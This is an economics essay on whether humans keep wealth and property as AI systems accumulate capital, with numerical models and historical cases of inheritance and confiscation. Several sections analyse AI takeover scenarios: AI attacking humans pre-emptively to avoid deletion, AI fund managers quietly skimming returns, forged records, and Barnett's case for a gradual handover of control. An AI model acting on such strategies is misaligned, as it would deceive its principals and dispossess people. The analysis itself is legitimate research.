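| Year | Human share of wealth | Human spending, as a multiple of year 0 | Cost of the original food and housing, as a share of human spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 20% |
| 100 | 83% | 1,100 | 24% |
| 153 | 50% | 45,000 | 39% |
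| 200 | 20% | 1.2 million | 100% |
| 250 | 5% | 40 million | 381% |

By year 200, people would need all their spending to buy the amount of food and housing they began with. Fifty years later, their falling share of total wealth would leave them able to afford only about a quarter of that amount, although they would still be extremely rich measured in factory-made goods.

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) makes this objection to the idea that even a tiny share of an astronomical GDP would be a fortune. It cites the role of biofuels in recent famines, when fuel competed with food.

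The example is harsh in some respects. Better farming would ease the squeeze, and would end it if the land and energy needed for a meal halved every 23 years. Rising prices also don't hurt a family that grows its own food on its own land. But a family that owns only land and sells 3% of it each year to live on will have half its land left after 23 years.

The 10% return could not last either, since land would eventually limit production. But a lower return would slow wealth growth equally for both kinds of owner, and the 23 years depend only on the three-point gap between their growth rates.

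Machines also use up resources as they run, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes "predator-prey" dynamics in which this use competes with human consumption. Measured GDP can rise sharply because AI agents trade, write code and file lawsuits on an enormous scale, while the surplus left for people shrinks. In the stable version of the model, output grows fast enough to cover the agents' costs and a large rise in human consumption.

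### People and machines on the same land

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats both as entities that absorb resources, supply work, and multiply if they absorb more than they need to maintain themselves. The title refers to the English economist Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until incomes fall back to subsistence.

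In the simplest version of the model, output is:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is a fixed stock of land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to landowners.

Suppose α is one half, there are 100 units of land, and a machine does as much work as a person. Output is the square root of the product of land and the total number of workers, counting both people and machines. Keeping each population steady takes 1 unit of output a year per person and 0.25 per machine. The table shows where the numbers of people and machines settle if each group spends everything it earns.

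| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Wage per person | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, before machines exist | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Humans own all of it | 133 | 267 | 200 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Humans own five ninths | 100 | 800 | 300 | 0.17 | 33% |
| Humans own a quarter | 52 | 1,218 | 356 | 0.14 | 15% |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 1,600 | 400 | 0.125 | 0% |

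Each surviving person ends up with exactly 1 unit, so gains and losses appear as changes in population. Machines help humans who own all the land, because rents rise by more than wages fall. If humans own five ninths of the land, their share of output falls by two thirds, but they receive the same amount as before machines existed. If they own less than that, there are fewer people than before machines existed.

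People in rich countries have fewer children than they can feed, so the Malthusian assumption is doubtful for them. If the population stayed at 100 and humans owned all the land, each person would have 1.25 units. But having fewer children would not save people without land, because their wage of 0.25 or less is far below the 1 unit they need.

Korinek told the journalist James Pethokoukis, in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (2022), that comparative advantage guarantees that humans and machines can trade, but not that humans will earn enough from that trade to live on.

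If machines keep getting more productive, Korinek concludes, human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- Machines own no property, so humans keep everything that is scarce.
- Machines have no use for the scarce inputs that human goods require.
- Machines need something that only human labour can help to make.

Full automation rules out a lasting need for human labour. That leaves human ownership, or a machine economy that wants nothing humans live on.

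Better machines do not hurt people who keep their land. If a machine's upkeep in the example fell from 0.25 to 0.1, humans who kept five ninths of the land would more than double, to about 218. Their wages would shrink but their rents would grow. In this simple version, humans die out only if the land passes to machines.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists several ways machines could acquire land: an initial endowment, higher productivity and greater patience within the market, and force outside it. Machines that manage assets for humans might also keep some of the proceeds because the humans cannot check what they do. Economists call such gains agency rents. Korinek suggests that large technology companies already behave a little like this, since they spend heavily on improving themselves and their shareholders have little control.

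Korinek argues that an economy does not need people to create demand, and that one "of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible".

### Can people own a slice of everything?

People might try to keep up by holding a broad index fund. Like Kulveit, the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that such a fund could capture new kinds of capital. An index mainly holds today's big companies, while most growth in a period of rapid change comes from companies that did not exist a few years earlier. Even in Silicon Valley, no fund can buy into every start-up, and some of the fastest-growing firms need little outside money.

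Millidge adds that owners who understand the new sectors less well than AI systems cannot capture all the value that independent AI agents create. If a data centre rents out computing power for $10 an hour, an agent that earns $12 an hour with it keeps $2, which it can invest. The owner would have to know what that agent earns to charge it $12.

Small losses of share add up over time. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they own half the economy after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, they own less than 1% after seven. In the 153-year example, if the index returned 8% while machine owners earned 10%, the machine owners would overtake humans in year 92. At those returns, it would take them about 230 years to overtake humans who spent nothing.

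*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) applies a similar idea to the stock market. Its model has ordinary households, who can buy public shares, and AI owners, who hold private capital that households cannot buy. When AI takes off, AI stocks pay out a larger part of all dividends, yet households' share of total consumption drops. For instance, if total consumption rose from 100 to 150 while the household share fell from 60% to 30%, households would consume less in absolute terms, 45 instead of 60.

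Today's start-up founders are human, so an index that misses their companies moves wealth from one group of people to another. It moves wealth to machines only if AI systems are allowed to hold shares or keep profits. Millidge's argument is also mainly about relative wealth and control. Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than now for decades or longer, and that their survival after that would depend on how much AI systems wanted the same resources.

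People could also hire AI systems to invest for them. A loyal AI fund manager would spot new companies as early as any machine owner, and could found some itself. Human-owned funds would then fall behind machine-owned ones only because people spent from them. This argument is convincing if the managers stay loyal, but a manager that quietly kept one percentage point of the return each year would shorten the 153 years to about 115.

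*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives one reason AI systems might not stay loyal to humans. In its model, AI systems need restoring after shocks, and humans have a limited capacity to restore those that cooperate with them. If that capacity is 1,000 units, a hundred systems get 10 units each, while a million get 0.001 each. A system that can restore 1 unit by itself has good reason to cooperate when there are a hundred systems and almost none when there are a million. An increase in the number of AI systems can therefore remove the incentive to stay aligned even if no system gets better at repairing itself. This matters less for AI fund managers if their owners decide which copies run.

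### Humans as retirees

Robin Hanson is more optimistic about people who own capital but cannot earn wages. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares a future of vastly superior robots to a country where one might retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mostly about low prices, good company and safety from theft. Hanson therefore thinks a shared law matters more than whether robots have human values, and that human "retirement income" would buy a comfortable, though not central, place in that future.

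Hanson's *The Age of Em* makes a similar prediction for a world of uploads, which Hanson calls ems. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2016), humans live far from the ems' cities, "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments".

In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan's restatement, machines are so numerous that competition pushes wages down to subsistence for machines and humans alike. Humans stay rich because they also own land, capital and robots, while the machines have only their wages.

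In one row of Korinek's example, humans own all the land and the machines are "emancipated but broke". Machines that earn only enough to keep running cannot save, so they can never buy out the humans. This holds only if every machine stays broke. If a few earned slightly more than their upkeep and reinvested the difference, they would start on the same path as the machine owners who held 1%.

Hanson's retirees would also need the right investments. A pension that grows at 7% would not keep them comfortable if the price of land and energy rose at 10%. Whether machines would obey a law protecting the retirees' property is a separate question.

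### Is a gradual handover acceptable?

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, accepts that humans may end up with a small share of wealth and questions whether that would be bad. He argues that sophisticated AI systems with preferences of their own could deserve control over the future as much as human children do. He thinks that if they acquired it lawfully and peacefully, humans' loss of control would be troubling only to someone with a special loyalty to the human species.

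Barnett also expects people alive at the time to gain, because new workers, human or artificial, bring innovation and trade, which have usually enriched existing owners. Barnett agrees that endless population growth would exhaust resources, but points out that humans multiplying at 1% a year would exhaust them too, and suggests a population cap for both. Prices might also discourage anyone from creating more AI systems than resources could support. But prices alone could allow too many, because whoever creates a system may not pay for the land and energy it later claims.

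The economics does not resolve the objections to the moral argument. Most people alive today probably want their descendants to shape the future, and if preferences matter morally, that wish counts too. People might also mind losing their independence even if they were rich. And if the reply is that people should come to value whoever takes over, the same reasoning would make any takeover acceptable, including a bad one.

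### Ends, earnings and spending

The models' predictions depend heavily on whether machines have goals of their own. Korinek notes that absorbing resources does not require consciousness or a soul. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced goods, traded, helped one another temporarily and bargained over opportunities. But the experimenters had built in this need for energy, which gave the agents an obvious reason to earn. Trading to keep running is also very different from building a fortune over 150 years.

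An AI system might not need ambitions to accumulate wealth. A perpetual trust instructed to reinvest everything would grow just as fast as the machine owners in the example, even if the software running it had no goals beyond following the trust's documents.

Whether machines may keep their earnings matters more, because if every AI system had to pass all its returns to human owners, its savings would be human savings. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers a late stage of automation in which AI systems no longer do this, and autonomous systems produce most output and absorb a growing part of it. People would then have to decide how much of the machines' capital to harvest each year and how much to leave to grow.

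Human spending may matter most. In the 153-year example, people spend 3% of their wealth, so their spending grows by 7% a year. If their spending started at the same level but grew by 6% a year, they would permanently keep about 96% of all wealth. After a century they would be spending about 400 times as much as at the start, compared with 1,100 times in the 153-year example.

This would require restraint from each generation. Because some families save more than others, humanity as a whole could keep most of its wealth while most people ended up with almost none.

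Land makes restraint harder. An owner who lives on land whose rent rises 10% a year is in effect spending 10% more each year, because they give up that rent. An impatient owner would be tempted to sell, especially if machines could earn more from the land and so outbid any human. Korinek therefore suggests a human "reservation" in which people would have restricted property rights. If those rights let people use land but not sell it, they could not spend its value.

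## Would machines or states respect human property?

In the models discussed so far, people fall behind, overspend or lose their wages, but nobody takes what they own. Several AI researchers doubt that property would be so secure. In a reply to Trammell and Patel collected by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, compares relying on a legal title against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz adds that Trammell and Patel want heavy taxes on wealth, which is already a mild way of overriding property.

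A title to a farm is worth something only while courts, police and neighbours uphold it. A stronger party has reason to respect the title if it would lose more by seizing the farm than the farm is worth, counting losses from the fight and any trade or trust the seizure destroyed.

### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, uses game theory to analyse this choice. It considers AI systems that have goals different from their owners', can plan, and are roughly as powerful as people. The law treats such a system as the property of the company that made it, so the company may delete or retrain it, and the police would help. The system therefore has reason to disable people before they disable it, and people who foresee this have reason to act even sooner.

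Their preprint gives these payoffs, in arbitrary units:

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

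A law against needlessly deleting AI systems might help, but threatening to punish the AI would not, because it already expects deletion. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans under such a law would still make the AI work for them but would treat it less harshly, giving the AI a payoff of 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI prefers this to a war, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000.

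This peace is fragile. If a one-sided victory were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could both give the AI more than 1,000 and give humans more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to repeal a law that cost them something every year.

### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, since the victim of a breach could not go to court. But a court could enforce an agreement to swap a vaccine design for computing time.

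In one example, each trade is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001 units, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

That calculation counts a trade far in the future as much as one today. A large enough discount on future trades makes attacking the better choice however many trades would follow, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only raise the number needed. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking always yields more. At a discount rate of 5% a year, keeping the peace would take about 84 trades a year. Machine owners might be very patient, which helps them outgrow people but would also make them safer trading partners.

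Peace also requires trust. Even after the change in the law, a side that expects to be attacked does best to attack, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, trading beats attacking only if each side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. That threshold rises to 99.9% if trade is worth 5,001 and falls to 10% if it is worth 14,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting rights could itself signal that people intend to trade, which would matter most when the gains from trade were small.

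The model's least realistic feature is that the game ends after a successful attack. A victorious AI would presumably keep working and trading with other AI systems. It would lose only what humans had contributed, which might be very little under full automation.

Salib and Goldstein reply that humans could keep a comparative advantage if the AI is limited by something that humans don't use. An AI short of advanced chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because chips used for maintenance couldn't do more valuable work. But they write that an AI short of energy would do better to "let humans starve in the dark". Their condition is close to Korinek's, that machines have no use for the scarce inputs that human goods require.

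Some evidence also suggests that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis randomly assigned to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from groups that could all produce things the others wanted, so they are weak evidence about people who have nothing to sell.

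Property rights could also help an AI grow so strong that it no longer needs peace with humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems no right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their abilities secret, and would bar them from buying weapons or political influence. They accept that no legal right would restrain an AI that could win without losses and had no use for trade with humans.

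### How much a fight would have to cost

Another of Salib and Goldstein's examples does not involve trade. Two equally strong sides know that a war would destroy 20% of everything. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each expects to get 40% from war, on average, and prefers any peaceful division that gives it more.

The same calculation works for unequal sides. The table assumes that machine owners act as one and care only about their expected share.

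| Chance that machines win | Share of resources the war destroys | Largest share humans could hold without making war worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Owning a smaller share makes people safer from attack because there is less to take. Humans who had let their share fall to 1.2% over a century of comfortable spending would be safe in the third row but not in the fourth. Their safety would depend on whether their share shrank faster than the risks and costs of war.

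Nothing forces a machine that has grown stronger to keep to a division of the economy it accepted when it was weaker. People who foresaw this might attack early, while they still had an even chance of winning. But if the economy were going to grow more than twentyfold, 2% of the later economy would be worth more than the 40% of the current one they could expect from fighting now. Fast growth therefore makes an early war less attractive, provided people expect to keep the 2%.

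### Could machines need the same property system?

In *The case for AI property rights*, published at the end of 2025, Guive Assadi expects AI systems that own property to protect the rules of ownership, even when those rules also protect people who do no work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all and win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then fear losing their own property and stop working and investing, as people did when the Bolsheviks confiscated farms and factories.

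In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the podcaster Daniel Filan objected that working AI systems could take property from owners who produce nothing without threatening one another. Assadi replied that every AI system expects to become obsolete, so a modestly capable system that helped rob unproductive humans would set a precedent that its successors could apply to it.

A few systems might be so good that they never became obsolete. Assadi thinks even they would suffer if weaker systems, after seeing humans robbed, went on strike or asked for higher pay. Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could threaten to wreck those computers first, and that computers are easier to ruin than land.

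Suppose machine owners discount future income by 5% a year, could seize all human property without a fight, and would divide it in proportion to what they already had. The table shows how large a yearly risk of losing everything would cancel their gain and so deter them.

| Human share of all assets | Growth in machine owners' wealth from seizing it | Yearly risk that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
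| 90% | 900% | 45% |
| 25% | 33% | 1.7% |
| 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.06% |

Assadi's argument is therefore strong if humans own little and weak if they own nearly everything. Alaska is an easy case, since $1 trillion would add only about half a percent to the wealth of other American households. While people still own most assets, they would have to rely on their ability to defend them.

Even a tiny risk of being robbed themselves would deter machine owners from robbing humans only if they believed that robbing humans makes robbing machines more likely. Assadi describes three situations in which they might not believe this: one AI system becomes far stronger than everyone else, AI systems learn to coordinate almost perfectly, or they agree that property rights are for AI systems alone. He puts the chance of a sudden explosion in ability, driven by AI improving its own software, at 5–10%. Otherwise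 he expects many kinds of AI to join the economy gradually and work in the same organisations as people, so the world would not obviously divide into humans against machines.

Denying AI systems any rights would make the division between them and humans more obvious, and slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people. Assadi also expects property rights to give companies a stronger reason to build AI systems that share their goals, since a company could then recover its training costs only if the system chose to hand over its wages. Filan asked why anyone would need property rights if companies could already build such obedient systems. Assadi answered that the values of later generations may drift.

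Assadi doesn't think a gap in sophistication would be enough to exclude people. A man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon doesn't rob him. But Amazon and the seller are subject to the same government, which would punish Amazon for robbing him. Assadi's own counterexample, the British colonisation of Tasmania, involved two societies that shared no legal system, and he treats it as a warning about AI arriving suddenly.

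Filan's harder example is pigs, which people should spare by Assadi's logic in case stronger beings later treat people as people treat pigs. Assadi replied that pigs cannot take part in a system of reciprocal rights, and that most people have never thought about future AI. But Filan thinks that even among people who work on AI risk, most are not vegetarians. This group may be small and unrepresentative, but its behaviour suggests that a remote fear of the same treatment has little effect on what people enjoy doing.

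### Losing property without theft

Even if AI systems never stole anything, people could lose most of what they own. In an online discussion of Salib and Goldstein's article, a commenter asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. One author replied that this depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something, and noted that spending shifted towards other goods and services as factories became more productive in the twentieth century.

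That reply is about wages, but even if wages stayed high, machine owners who reinvested more of their returns could gradually overtake people, much as in the 153-year example.

Legislation could dispossess people faster than rising land prices alone. Suppose a family earns 50,000 a year and pays a 1% tax on land worth 100,000, which is 2% of its income. If demand from machine owners raises land prices by 10% a year while the family's income grows by 7%, the tax would take all of its income after about 130 years, even at an unchanged rate. Raising the rate to 5% would shorten this to about 77 years. The family would have to sell, probably to a machine owner, who would be taxed at the same rate.

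Assadi's argument gives landowners little reason to expect protection. Confiscating factories discourages people from building more, but a land tax does not reduce the amount of land. Machine owners could support such a tax and still trust the law to protect the rest of their property. They would not need votes if they could pay for campaigns, lobbyists and legal advice.

Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote, yet governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from their presence. If machine owners came to dominate politics, humans would have the same protection only if they contributed something that a harsh tax would drive away.

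Owners also need to be able to prove what they own. A small shareholder usually has an entry in a broker's database and relies on the broker, the company and the courts to agree about it. If AI systems could forge documents, calls and video cheaply, an individual might be unable to show that a transfer was fraudulent, or even to notice that part of a dividend was missing. Company structures and contracts could become so complicated that people legally signed away their rights without realising it.

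Not everyone would necessarily lose their claims to property. Courts and banks worked for centuries with written records that anyone could forge, largely because certain institutions depended on a reputation for honesty. People would lose their claims if forging records became much cheaper than checking them and no trusted institution would check them for small owners. Rich owners could pay for their own checks, so everyone else would probably lose their claims first.

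### Why governments look after people

People without property would depend on the state, and so would owners who needed it to enforce their titles. Rudolf Laine, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that modern states treat their citizens well partly because they need them. Since the Industrial Revolution, a strong state has needed educated workers, customers with money, and enough freedom for science and business to flourish. Workers could strike and soldiers could refuse orders. If machines did all this work, a government could ignore its citizens without becoming poorer or weaker.

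Laine worries mainly that payments would depend on goodwill, and that people born without capital could never change their position. Hunger is a lesser concern, because if the wealth of American billionaires grew roughly 70,000-fold, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Laine sees democracy as the best protection but says only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies.

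*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, extends the argument to the economy and culture as well as the state. All three serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human work, spending and consent. As AI systems replace people in each, the pressure to serve people weakens. Companies that no longer need human workers or customers can use their money to change laws, and a state that collects most of its taxes from those companies has little reason to resist. This can happen without any AI system planning a takeover, because each step can be a sensible response to competition.

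Competition between states would add to the pressure, but how much depends on the share of income a state spends on its people. Suppose every asset earns 10% a year, compounded continuously, and each state reinvests whatever it doesn't spend on its people. A state that spends 20% of its income on them grows by 8% a year, and one that spends nothing grows by 10%. After a century, the second is about seven times as rich as the first, which could give it a decisive military advantage. If the first state spent only 2%, its rival would be 22% richer. A very rich state could keep its people comfortable on 2%, so competition alone would not force it to abandon them.

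Rulers may also share power because they fear revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave people the vote for this reason. Suppose ten rich people receive 70 of an economy's 100 units of income, and ninety poor people share the other 30, a third of a unit each. If the poor revolted and took all the remaining income, they would have two thirds of a unit each even if the revolution destroyed 40 units.

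The rich could promise higher wages or welfare during an uprising, but the poor would know that the rich might break the promise once the crowds went home. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing because it lets them set taxes in later years. In this account, the poor have power because they can revolt, so democracy could survive the end of wages.

Automation would matter if it made revolts hopeless. Suppose the poor have no income of their own and robot police cut a revolt's chance of success to 1%, with failed rebels losing everything. Each poor person could then expect to gain 1% of two thirds of a unit by revolting. The rich could prevent a revolt by paying each of them slightly more than that, about 0.6 units in total. In an economy a thousand times as large, the same share would give each poor person twenty times as much as before. If a revolt had no chance of success, the poor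 would get nothing unless the rich were generous.

People who can already vote have some protection, because someone would have to take the vote away from them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's later work, elites find coups more attractive as democratic taxes rise. Laine thinks AI armies could make coups easier, since fewer people would have to cooperate, but also that the armies' software could be written to prevent them from taking part. Small owners might therefore depend more on who writes and checks that software than on the wording of property law.

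Trammell and Patel respond to the worry about democracy by arguing that power can rest on the ability to destroy. People who produce nothing may still be able to cut cables and burn data centres, and weak insurgents have often inflicted heavy losses on stronger armies. But Filan expects owners to guard computers better as they become more valuable, and surveillance could stop people from organising. A government that feared sabotage would also have a reason to disarm its citizens before it stopped paying them.

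Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. Losing that production would hurt AI systems far more than people, who can live without such chips. But a government or company would have to control the system, so it might deter AI systems from taking human property without preventing a state from taking its own citizens' property.

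## Historical records: how owning classes kept or lost their property

States have taken property from their own subjects many times, usually after passing a law to allow it. Owners have also lost property through falling prices, taxes and division among heirs. Tax registers, land surveys and acts of parliament record some of these losses in enough detail to measure them.

### Inherited wealth in France

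France has taxed inheritances since 1791, and for most of that time its tax offices kept unusually full records. Piketty (2010) used them in *On the Long Run Evolution of Inheritance* to estimate the total wealth people passed on each year, at death or as gifts, as a share of national income.

| Period | Inheritances and gifts, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| 1820–1910 | 20–25% |
| 1920s and 1930s | under 10% |
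| 1950s | under 5% |
| 2008 | nearly 15% |

Piketty attributes the fall to the shocks of 1914 to 1945 and the fast growth that followed. War destroyed buildings and factories, and a long slump in asset prices did even more damage to fortunes. From 1949 to 1979 the economy grew by 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% between 1820 and 1913. At 5.2%, national income multiplies by 4.6 in thirty years. An heir who merely preserved a legacy worth ten years of average income in 1949 would have had only about two years' worth by 1979, compared with more than seven at 1.0% growth.

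Nineteenth-century heirs earned 5–6% a year on their assets while the economy grew by 1%, so they could spend about four fifths of their income and their wealth would still keep pace with the economy. Their experience is a poor guide to an economy where machine owners reinvest nearly everything, because growth there would come close to the rate of return. If assets returned 10% and the economy grew by 9%, an heir would have to save 90% of the return to keep pace.

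The recovery since the 1950s is less certain than the fall. Suppose, in round numbers, that private wealth equals six years of national income, 1.2% of adults die each year, and the dead were 1.2 times as rich as the average adult. Their estates then equal 8.6% of national income each year. If gifts from living people add another 80%, the total is 15.6%.

In an unfinished draft, *Comment on Piketty (2011) "On the Long-Run Evolution of Inheritance"*, François Geerolf objects that the high figure for gifts after 2000 rests on a single year, 2006, when new tax rules had made giving unusually attractive. Geerolf thinks Piketty's total may be twice as high as it should be. In the example, cutting gifts to 40% of estates, their level in the 1980s, lowers the total only to 12.1%. The total would halve only if Geerolf were also right on other points, such as that Piketty allows too much for undeclared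 and tax-exempt property.

Better data could settle the dispute, but France has had no detailed inheritance statistics since 2006, according to Masson's *Réformer l'héritage aujourd'hui* (2026). Masson estimates that the inheritance flow rose from 8.5% of disposable income in 1980 to 20% in 2020. Disposable income is about 70% of national income, so the 2020 figure is roughly 14% of national income, the measure Piketty uses. In *Repenser l'héritage* (2021), the government's economic advisers Dherbécourt, Fack and colleagues say that inherited wealth has risen from 35% to 60% of all French wealth since the early 1970s. Geerolf puts the inherited share well below 50% in a companion draft, *Comment on Alvaredo, Garbinti, Piketty (2017)*. In a 2026 report, the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, calls for a new survey.

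The total flow also doesn't show who receives it. Dherbécourt and colleagues simulated what one generation would inherit over a lifetime. Half would receive less than €70,000 each, while the top 0.1% would average about €13 million. Masson calls the simulations heroic, but they are the best available.

The richest tenth of the French held 90% of wealth on the eve of the First World War and hold 50–60% now, according to testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Thomas Piketty, économiste* (2026). Most of the share they lost went to the next 40% of the population, who had owned almost nothing. Governments contributed to this shift by taxing fortunes after the wars. West Germany's 1952 levy took up to half of the largest fortunes. It was worth about 60% of a year's GDP, and owners paid it over many years.

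In a later essay, *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* (2025), Piketty says that politics, revolts and wars drove the long movement towards equality, and that technology did not determine it. But the French middle class also needed income to save from, and for most families that was a wage. In an economy without wages, a levy on fortunes could still break up large holdings, but other people would get a share only if the government gave them one.

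### Florentine families after six centuries

In 1427 the Republic of Florence, short of money for its wars with Milan, surveyed the property of every household. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared this survey with the city's tax records for 2011. They could not trace individual family trees, so they matched people by surname. They estimated how rich each surname was in 1427, then tested whether people with the richer surnames were also richer in 2011. The match covered about 800 surnames and 52,000 modern taxpayers.

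People whose surnames put their ancestors at the 90th percentile of wealth in 1427 now have about 12% more wealth than those whose ancestors were at the 10th percentile. For earnings, the difference is 5%. When Barone and Mocetti randomly shuffled the modern surnames a million times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced links as strong as the real ones.

The persistence is surprising, but the decline is much larger. Barone and Mocetti's estimates imply that, in the Renaissance, the richer of those two groups had very roughly a hundred times the wealth of the other. Its descendants are, on average, 12% richer than the other group's.

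If each generation kept half of its parents' relative advantage, a family's lead would shrink to about a millionth of its original size after twenty generations. Each generation would have had to keep about 83% to leave the link that Barone and Mocetti found. They suggest that Florence was far less mobile before industrialisation than it is now, so that share probably changed over time.

Surnames are a crude measure of descent. Some people who share a name with a Renaissance family descend from newcomers who settled in the city later, which would make the true link stronger than the measured one. Families who left Florence are missing from the data. Barone and Mocetti also had to estimate modern wealth using income from buildings, so their estimates would miss a fortune held in shares or a foreign trust, the assets that matter most for an automated economy.

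Studies of other places also find that wealth persists for generations. Barone and Mocetti cite work by Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins, who followed rare English surnames and found that wealth was still correlated between relatives five generations apart. Clark argues more broadly that status persists at a high and nearly constant rate across centuries and countries. Critics reply that studies of distinctive surnames measure how fast whole groups, such as ethnic minorities, catch up with everyone else, which can be much slower than individual families move up or down.

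### Estates that their owners could not sell

An English landowner who feared that an heir would sell the family estate could entail it, leaving it to a line of descendants instead of to one person outright. But the current holder could break the entail through a collusive lawsuit. In the seventeenth century, lawyers closed this gap with the strict settlement.

The settlements that Bogart and Richardson (2008) describe in *Making Property Productive* gave the current holder the land only for life and named his eldest son, often before the son was born, as the next in line. They also provided incomes for widows, younger children and other relatives. Nobody could change these terms until the son turned 21, when father and son together could break the entail. Usually they signed a new settlement instead, which made the son another holder for life and tied the land up until his own son came of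 age.

Families had to persuade a 21-year-old heir to renew the arrangement in each generation, although it looked perpetual. They succeeded often enough that between a quarter and three quarters of English land was under settlement at the peak. The custom lasted from the mid-seventeenth century to the end of the nineteenth, mostly among the aristocracy and gentry. Other English families generally divided their property equally, as the economist David Ricardo noted in 1820.

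Settled estates stayed whole, but their holders could do little with them. A holder for life could not sell or mortgage the land, grant a lease that would outlast him, or open a new mine unless the settlement allowed it. A family might hold land over a coal seam or next to a growing town and be unable to profit from it. Bogart and Richardson counted roughly 3,500 acts of Parliament between 1660 and 1830 that altered rights in particular estates, mostly to allow sales, leases or improvements. The acts were concentrated around London and in industrial Lancashire. This pattern fits their view that loosening the rules helped the economy grow, though landowners would also have asked for more acts wherever land was already becoming more valuable.

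Selling settled land by private act of Parliament was slow and expensive. The UK's *Settled Land Act 1882* gave every holder for life a general power to sell. Trustees had to invest the proceeds for the same line of heirs, so a family could sell its land, hold railway bonds instead, and keep the fortune together.

The history of these estates suggests that a fortune can fall behind other wealth even when heirs cannot spend it, if its assets are also fixed. The perpetual trust in the earlier example grew at 10% a year because its trustees could invest in anything. If it had held only the assets its founder chose, it could have fallen behind when new kinds of capital appeared, as Kulveit and Millidge expect index funds to do.

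### Owners that never die

When a medieval English landholder died, his lord collected a payment from the heir. If the heir was a child, the lord took the land's profits until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, he took back the land. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost this income for good. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand".

Monasteries could gain land without saving much, because they received it as gifts and could not sell it. If landowners gave the Church 0.2% of the remaining private land each year and none of it returned to private owners, the Church would own 55% of the land after 400 years.

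In 1279 Edward I banned all permanent gifts of land to religious bodies. *The Mortmain Licensing System, 1280-1307* (2023) explains that the immediate lord had a year to seize any land given illegally. If he did nothing, the right passed to the lord above him, and so on up to the king. The king granted the first licence exempting a gift from the ban in 1280, and later kings increasingly charged for these licences. Historians doubt that the Church was still acquiring land at a threatening rate by 1279. The statute was therefore better at giving the Crown control over the Church's growth than at stopping it.

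The Crown took the land the monasteries already had much more abruptly. Henry VIII's officials surveyed the Church's income in 1535, and Parliament closed the smaller houses the next year. A rising in the north that year failed to stop the closures. By 1540 all the monasteries had closed, about 900 houses with some 12,000 monks, nuns, canons and friars, many of whom received pensions. The Crown had sold or given away most of the land by the time Henry died in 1547.

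*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021) compares parishes by how much land monasteries had owned there. The confiscation created a market in land that nobody had been able to buy before, and parishes where monasteries had owned more land later had more gentry and more industry.

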